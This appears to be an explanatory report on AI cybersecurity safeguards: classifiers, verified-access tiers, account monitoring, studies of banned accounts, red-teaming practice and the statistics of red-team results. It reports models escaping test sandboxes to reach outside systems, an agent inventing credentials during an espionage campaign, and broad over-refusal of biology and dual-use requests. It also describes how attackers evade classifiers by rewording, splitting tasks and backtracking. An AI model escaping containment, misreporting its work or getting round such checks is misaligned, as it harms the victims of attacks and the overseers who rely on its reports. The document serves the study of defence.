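Anthropic says it expected these false positives to frustrate people and accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. It gave the same reason for blocking almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests then triggered about 85% fewer fallbacks.

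That result supports Anthropic's argument that a broad classifier can be a temporary measure. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more harmful requests through. Better training can reduce both false alarms and misses by helping the classifier tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks dangerous requests, but it didn't publish how many it misses. Cybersecurity classifiers may be harder to improve this way, because defenders and attackers often send the same requests.

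### Wording that the classifier has not met

A classifier is itself a trained model, so it can misjudge text that differs from its training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests performed poorly on long ones, with no attacker involved. One reason is that many probes average their scores over the whole text. If a request of 10,000 tokens contains ten harmful ones that score 5 each, and all the others score −1, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. The researchers got better results with a design that uses the highest scores instead of the average, so it still detects the ten harmful tokens.

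Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe cut the estimated success rate of attacks on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, they measured this by replaying attacks that people had designed against Beam, and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Attackers who faced the probe directly could have changed their wording after each block.

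How well a classifier holds up depends heavily on who is attacking it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's two-stage exchange classifier, for example. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Developers can make classifiers better at handling unfamiliar wording. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training examples and a greater variety of rewriting generally improved results, including on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Developers can also repair a classifier much faster than they can retrain a chatbot. Anthropic had its fix for Amazon's technique ready in less than three weeks, but the company could start work only after somebody told it about the technique.

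## Restricting access and catching abuse afterwards

A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang can send the same request. To tell them apart, a developer has to learn something about the user, either before granting access or from what the account does later. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk depends on who is using a model and how much access they have, as well as on what the model can do.

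The formula for what a request reveals about its sender also works for an identity check. Suppose again that one in 1,000 people who ask about security is an attacker, and that 80% of defenders pass the check but only 2% of attackers do. Attackers then make up about one in 40,000 of those who pass. But the check also turns away a fifth of the defenders, and any attacker who passes gets a more dangerous tool than the public has.

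### Who gets the stronger models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company first gave the model to a group it chose, made up of 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

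In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. By then the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic wrote at the time that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5 with a wide safety margin.

Choosing members by hand gives a company a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI objects in principle to deciding access centrally and says it prefers objective criteria, such as automated identity checks.

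Anthropic has since moved towards published criteria too. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, and Project Glasswing's members are moving to the highest one.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
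| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it reported. A company's own testers must show that the company runs a serious security programme and give evidence of their own skill, such as professional certificates. A LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

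These checks verify applicants' identities much better than their permission to run a particular test. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see each approval. It relies on their word, as it would with an anonymous user, but it knows who a verified team is, has a contract with it and can revoke its access.

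OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now offers it in two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. They must show a government ID and pass "know your customer" checks like those at a bank, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also be adults, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. When a company applies, OpenAI verifies the business and then assesses whether it is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

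OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how the company's models handled advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue-tier access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue access removed the safeguards around the general model, but the model still refused because of its training. OpenAI therefore had to train a separate model for verified users who needed this kind of help. The test contained only difficult dual-use work, so the 2.0% does not measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

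OpenAI has been more cautious with its newest models. Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red access does so on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. So an independent researcher who passes every check still gets the standard safeguards on Astra.

### How verified access can fail

A group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. It had apparently used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Careful vetting of Glasswing's members could not have prevented this, because the group did not get in through a member.

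Another danger is that an attacker may have real credentials, which show skill but are much weaker evidence of how someone will use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. The Cyber Verification Program treats public credit for finding a flaw as evidence in a testing firm's favour, and it invites people who find flaws for rewards to apply for Defense Access. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were university students. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another.

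After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected users and apologised. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and the programme is not available in every region. Anthropic makes some allowance for smaller testing firms, which can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and proof of recent work. Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block approved users.

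Vetting a security firm also does not vet its customers. OpenAI therefore bans reselling Daybreak access or building it into a product for outsiders, except through a separate programme for partners. Anthropic requires further approval before a firm can use Claude for its clients, and the clients may not send prompts to the model or see its raw output.

### Watching accounts over time

Most users never apply for special access, and a criminal can steal the account of someone who has it, so developers also monitor how accounts are used. Comparing requests from different days can reveal a task that someone has split up. It can also reveal that an account normally used to write accounting software is suddenly being used to scan other companies' networks, which may mean that somebody has stolen the account.

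Such comparisons require a record of earlier activity, so Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it introduced Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction and then immediately discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated abuse can extend over many sessions and accounts.

When Anthropic's classifiers or human reviewers find serious abuse, its Threat Intelligence team investigates, bans the accounts and, where appropriate, informs the authorities and other companies. It notified victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, so that they could repair the damage. Its September 2026 report also lists network addresses and other traces that the attackers left. Other defenders can search their own records for these, and a rival developer might use them to recognise a banned user who has moved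 to its model.

Attacks can be much faster than investigations. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data in hours. Another went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning an account a week later may still protect the next victim, and developers can use the investigation's findings to improve the safeguards that work in real time. Anthropic has extended its classifiers and probes to cover behaviour it found typical of the most dangerous accounts.

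### The cost to privacy

Keeping data for 30 days means that Anthropic holds copies of its customers' source code, contracts and other confidential material. Many regulated businesses had preferred zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after analysing them, and they objected to the new policy for practical reasons. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and a firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts.

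In September 2026, Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any alerts directly to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. The customer must then provide staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

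This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, since a bank that learns of a stolen key has good reason to cancel it. It works less well if the culprit is an employee with influence over the security team, or if nobody reads the alerts. Anthropic promises monitoring across time and accounts, but doesn't say in the announcement whether its systems can connect activity in one customer's storage with activity in another's. That matters because thieves often hold keys from several companies at once.

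EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. For those customers, it suspended storage that it had just described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from businesses and notes that OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, the month before. After the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic's instructions for the Cyber Verification Program still described EFS as unavailable to most customers. The program requires data retention, but an organisation with an exemption can use it without retention for internal work.

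Large, identifiable companies are probably among the customers least likely to attack anyone. However, Anthropic says that some of the attempted misuse it saw involved credentials stolen from businesses, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring.

### Evidence from banned accounts

In the largest public study of this kind of abuse, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

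The most common specific aim was developing malware, which 560 of the accounts (67%) sought help with. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, so most attackers used it to prepare for an intrusion rather than to run the later stages. Four in five accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

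risk = threat from the user + contribution of the model + actual or possible impact

The score is the sum of its three parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. For example, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score is therefore a guide to which cases deserve attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

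The share of the accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activities are becoming more dangerous, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The way the accounts were selected could explain much of the rise in the share rated medium risk or higher. They were not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts. The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. In the first half of the year, there was about one account of medium or higher risk for every two of low risk. In the second half, there were about five for every four, so the ratio rose about 2.5 times. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at catching and documenting serious abusers relative to minor ones, the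 share would have risen by this much even if the attackers had not changed. Anthropic also released more capable models during the year, which could have raised the model's contribution to the risk score without any change in who was using it.

The researchers have some further evidence of a real shift. Requests to find accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, and requests to automate the removal of data rose by 6.2%, while requests to develop attack tools fell by 12%. These changes are fairly small and come from the same selected accounts.

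Shares of a selected group also cannot show whether the total number of attackers is growing. The study leaves out everyone whom Anthropic did not catch, including anyone who passed as a defender, and attackers who use other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the data probably understates what they are doing. The figure of 560 counts accounts that sought help with malware, not people who ended up with working malware.

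### Two years of espionage and extortion

One of the accounts' users, the espionage group GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic exposed the group in November 2025. Its operators posed as legitimate security testers, connected Claude Code to ordinary testing tools, and used it to break into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. According to ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, the group had Chinese backing, and AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at only four to six decision points in each intrusion.

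The agents were not entirely reliable. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Anthropic admitted that Claude invented usernames and passwords and presented public information as secrets it had extracted. An operator who has to check every result loses some of the benefit of automation.

GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, and several accounts with low risk scores used more. The group was so dangerous because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and choose what to do next. A monitoring system that only counts suspicious topics would have ranked the group with dozens of less dangerous users. Monitoring also has to examine the order of the actions and how much the model is deciding on its own.

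Anthropic now expects anyone who wants to use its newer models for penetration testing to apply for Red Team Access, and asks for independent proof of the team's work. A false claim in a prompt should therefore no longer be enough to get this kind of help, if the classifiers recognise what the user is asking for.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of that period, and the report presents the most notable cases Anthropic found, not all misuse. Any help an attacker got through Fable's fallback would also have come from an Opus model.

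The cases also show how much attackers could do with the weaker models. One espionage group, whose activity fits public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. An affiliate of ShinyHunters stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider. Tight limits on Mythos did not protect these victims, though they may have prevented worse attacks on others.

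### Stolen keys, resellers and open models

Software connects to a commercial model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account and determines who pays. A thief can use the model as if he were the account's owner. According to Anthropic, criminals can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. Hiding behind the owner's name weakens any safeguard that depends on trusting the account. One hacktivist campaign against European political organisations ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and its operator mixed the traffic with that of the real owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other victims.

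These thefts help explain the strict account security rules for verified users. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys. A seven-day key would have expired well before those three weeks ended, although a thief who still had access to the victim's systems might have stolen its replacement.

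Most stolen access comes from customers who accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps or websites. Brokers buy the keys and supply resellers, who offer cheap access to commercial models. A reseller puts many strangers on someone else's account, so the developer can't tell which requests come from the same person. Some resellers also cheat their buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

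Criminals have also tried to get the newest models by attacking AI companies. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty of them in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It stole keys from one AI company that had access to several developers' models, but never reached the Claude model.

Other services advertise "uncensored" chatbots, meaning ones that do not refuse requests, but a buyer may not know which model they run on. If the service secretly relies on a commercial model, the model's developer can still find the account and close it. If it runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer has no account to close. The operator decides whether to use classifiers, can train the model not to refuse, and does not have to show anyone the logs.

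How much restricting access helps depends on how far open models lag behind the restricted ones. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released one to two months earlier, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting access to the best models therefore seems to do little to stop routine attacks, but it can give defenders a head start on the flaws that only those models can find. Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their programmes in roughly these terms and expect the advantage to be temporary.

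On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It linked lower costs for attackers to the wide availability of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Many of the attackers were using agent software designed for legitimate security testing. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. By that account, AI has so far helped attackers work faster, at larger scale and more persistently, and organisations that have neglected basic security are hit hardest.

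## How red teams attack a model before criminals do

Reviewing accounts can stop a criminal only after the abuse has begun. To find weaknesses sooner, developers use red teams, people or automated systems that attack a model so that its developer can fix what they find. The name comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which the side playing the enemy was red. Companies later applied the idea to computer security by hiring teams to break into their own networks.

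### From network security to chatbots

Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018 and grew out of the company's existing security teams. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The older security skills remained useful for finding flaws that testers would miss if they only typed prompts into the model. In an AI product that processed videos, for example, the team found an outdated piece of ordinary software that might have let an attacker reach internal systems.

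Anthropic's first large red-teaming exercise relied on amateurs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from the company's early chatbots. At each turn the chatbot offered two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, which helped make later chatbots safer.

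One safeguard in the study was a set of 14 sample conversations in which the assistant behaved well. It had worked in earlier tests with fixed prompts, but the crowdworkers found a chatbot with this safeguard about as easy to attack as one without it. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts were less hostile than messages from people who could respond to each answer. Reinforcement learning did better, and chatbots trained this way became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to the automated harmlessness score.

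### One round of attack and repair

Red teams first choose which harms to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the damage an attacker could do and working back to the ways of causing it, because the findings are then more likely to matter in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes tasks such as exploiting a flaw, developing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic picked tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete, so if a tester failed, it was probably because the safeguards had worked, not because the model lacked the skill. But such tasks reveal little about work that only Fable can do.

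A red team can also overlook a whole category of harm. Ganguli and colleagues gave their red team open-ended instructions to encourage creativity, and nobody thought to ask for malicious code, although the models had learned from Python programs.

Next, the testers need access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave its government testers, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute. They received versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores as they tested. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added safeguard. They could tell from the scores whether a new wording had brought a request closer to getting through.

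With this much help, testers find more weaknesses, and probably find them faster than a criminal who learns only that a request was blocked. Testers with too little access find fewer, and probably more slowly. One bounty programme rewarded people for getting past Fable's safeguards. Its participants could not connect their own software to the model or go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, though a criminal with an API key could do both.

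Red teams also need a safe place to test what an agent can attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. These tests measured hacking ability rather than safeguards, but a red team that persuades an agent to attack something runs a similar risk.

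Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. Real attackers also tend to prefer simple methods, so the researchers advise red teams to try those first. The number of attempts can be a poor measure of how thoroughly a team has tested a model. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with a few words changed.

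Somebody then has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and people often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations and compared their ratings with the attackers' own. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, κ was 0.49. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, that value means they agreed on about three-quarters of the conversations.

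Cybersecurity testers can often run the model's code to see whether it works, but judging how much it would help a criminal takes more expertise. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges could recognise hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as cybersecurity, where the team relied on human experts.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks to make these judgements more consistent. Assessors give a jailbreak four scores: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. They add up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools always gets level 0. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

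Developers usually fix a weakness by retraining the model or a classifier. At Microsoft, the red team only reports problems, and the product teams decide how to fix them. A hasty fix may block the reported prompt but miss others like it. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address that whole class of attack. Fixes can also cause more false positives, as the classifier aimed at Amazon's technique did, so developers need to retest with harmless requests as well as attacks.

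A retest that only repeats the original attack can make a repair look more complete than it is. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, had developed an attack on an earlier version of Fable's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic released. The original attack would presumably have failed against the released version.

Developers also keep old attacks and run them against each new model, which is called regression testing. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran all the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods. Because a model's answers vary, a single run can miss an attack that still works. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, it takes 150 independent runs to have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Regression tests also cover only known attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the company also ran new rounds of attacks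 with its latest automated red teamers.

Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect such work ever to be complete. They aim to make a successful attack cost attackers more than they would gain from it.

### Who does the testing

Anthropic used several kinds of testers to check Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The table shows some of what it had reported by the launch in June 2026.

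| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, and sometimes several steps of an agent's attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days adapting one attack and about five trying another method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
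| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Government institutes don't profit from a model's release, and their staff know about threats to national security that a company may not understand. They can also work with a developer for a long time. Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases. But the arrangement it described was voluntary, so the institutes depended on the company's goodwill for access. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards,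 as well as staff and computing power for testing.

The British institute has some freedom to speak publicly about its work. Anthropic printed the institute's findings on Fable in the institute's own words, including that its testers had found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a member of the institute's red team publicly discussed its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not name the models when he compared how well they had resisted attack. The institute could not delay Fable's launch, and was still testing the safeguards when Anthropic released the model.

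Outside firms bring specialist skills for a limited time. A firm that finds a serious jailbreak shows its skill, but may also worry about annoying the client that pays it. OpenAI also hires such firms and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, asks them to get past all its defences, as a determined and well-funded attacker would. The client can usually decide how to present the results. Anthropic wrote its own summary of the firms' findings on Fable and left one firm unnamed. The unnamed firm had the most flattering result, with Fable refusing every harmful single request even when the firm used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

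Bounty programmes attract a wider variety of people. Paying for results gives them a strong reason to succeed, but also a reason to leave when success looks unlikely. Anthropic's private bounty was so difficult that the company started paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. Identity checks and the programme's short duration had already limited the number of attempts. The public bounty was much larger, but 100,000 attempts in about 1,000 hours average 36 seconds each. Most were probably quick variations, unlike the days of work that Trajectory Labs put into a single attack.

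Participants may want to publish what they find, which can conflict with the developer's interest in fixing it first. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak scores the maximum for discoverability once it is public, but can score zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. People outside any programme can post their results, as Pliny the Liberator did with his screenshots from Fable.

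Automated attackers can run continuously and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it succeeds. Microsoft uses its own free tool, PyRIT, to rewrite prompts, carry out attacks and score the answers. Anthropic built its attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. The attacker can split a task into pieces, and when a classifier blocks it, it can return to an earlier point and try again. It completed 73% of the test tasks against Opus 4.7 with normal safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable.

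The 5% figure could overstate or understate the danger. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the tasks were simple, and that some required only encrypting files on a remote server, so the attacks that still succeeded may have been fairly harmless. But Anthropic had trained Fable's classifiers on attacks from its own automated red teamers. If the attacker in the test used similar methods, one using unfamiliar methods might succeed more often.

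### Why companies keep their own teams

Employees can start attacking a model before it is ready to show to anyone outside the company. They know how the safeguards work and can see the classifiers' mistakes directly, so they waste less time on attacks that have no chance. Using employees also limits the number of people who could leak a jailbreak that criminals could still use. Employees can pass a finding the same day to the engineers who will fix it, without a contract or an identity check.

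In-house red teams have a conflict of interest because they work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic decided for itself that the 5% success rate did not indicate a significant weakness. Given how simple the tasks were, it may well have been right, but outsiders could not check because the company did not publish the successful attacks. The conflict is hard to remove because publishing working attacks can be dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues observed that most organisations have strong incentives not to share what their red teams find, which may be embarrassing as well as dangerous. They did publish their own collection of attacks, after weighing the risk that somebody might use it to train a more harmful model.

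Critics also question the value of a company's claim to have red-teamed a model. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry cases and research and concluded that it was still unclear exactly what the term covered. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

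A staff team may also share too many assumptions. Anthropic's testers tried to get Fable to carry out attacks. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers got their result by asking it to repair some code, a much more ordinary request. Outsiders miss things too. In 2022, Anthropic's staff used role-play to get harmful answers, a method that Ganguli and colleagues did not find in the crowdworkers' attacks. The best argument for using both groups is that they tend to miss different things.

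### The effort behind Fable 5

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved employees from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. It did not say how many had worked on them before.

Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, but the system card accounts for only part of that time. The largest item it reports is the public bounty. Anthropic's staff, the private bounty and the US government's testers presumably account for much of the rest. In the public bounty, people attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had the same second-stage classifier as Fable but a different probe. The result is still useful evidence about Fable, but the bounty could have missed a weakness in Fable's probe.

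OpenAI describes similar work on Astra, with internal and external red teams, automated attacks and repeated rounds of fixes. Neither its *Safety overview* nor *Path to Astra* says how many people or hours were involved, so they don't show which company put in more effort.

Testing continued after Fable's launch. When Anthropic restored the model in July, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, and invited researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also announced a team to watch the main channels for such reports day and night. OpenAI has a 24-hour response programme for the same purpose. A jailbreak can spread within hours of being posted, so a report that waits over a weekend may be read too late to be much use.

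### The strain on testers

Red teamers deliberately produce disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of it, and say that they need ways to step back from the work and mental health support. Anthropic's contracts require the firms that supply its crowdworkers to follow wellness standards.

In their study, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. Reviewers could also talk to one another and to the researchers in a chat channel. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which the researchers calculated was at least California's minimum wage. In surveys, participants reported few negative emotions, and many said they enjoyed the task.

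The reviewers' survey answers probably make the work look easier than it is for a full-time team. The survey was optional, and people who found the task upsetting could stop and do something else. An employee who tests models every day before a launch has less choice. Cybersecurity testers also spend more time on code than on violent or abusive text, so long hours and deadlines may strain them more than the content does.

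## What red-team results can and cannot prove

Red-teaming can prove that a safeguard has a weakness but not that it has none, because a failed attempt shows only that one team, with its own skills and limited time, did not find one. Developers and governments want to know how likely a criminal is to succeed. Red-team results help them estimate this, but the estimate also depends on assumptions about attackers that no test of the model can check.

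### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers draw 3,000 harmful requests at random from everything attackers might send, and the safeguards stop all of them. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because a limited test can easily miss a rare failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible:

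(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard holds in all 3,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 0.1%. But a persistent attacker can also make 3,000 attempts, and at a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

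Real attackers also don't choose wordings at random; they abandon those that fail, refine those that come close and copy those that worked for others. The private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions without a success, which by this formula would put the safeguards' failure rate below 0.15%. That limit applies only to further submissions of the same kind from similar people. Specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute got Fable to answer single harmful questions within hours, although the two exercises may not have counted success in the same way.

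A similar calculation works for time. If a team finds jailbreaks at a steady average rate, T hours without one gives 95% confidence that the average search takes more than about T/3 hours. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one ransomware task against Fable's classifiers and failed, which is compatible with an average search of only about seven hours. Hours from different people don't simply add up, because a hundred people who spend ten hours each may all try the same obvious methods, while one person who spends a thousand hours can keep learning.

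An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests and failed to refuse 8.5%. Perhaps every jailbreak in the set works 8.5% of the time, in which case an attacker who tries any of them ten times has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Or perhaps 8.5% of the jailbreaks work every time and the rest never do. Retrying a failed jailbreak would then be useless, but anyone who learned of one that works would always succeed.

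These formulas leave out the attacker's risk of being banned. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. The attacker then has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, whereas without bans an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. With ten accounts the chance rises to about 84%, so the effectiveness of bans depends heavily on how hard it is to open or steal another account.

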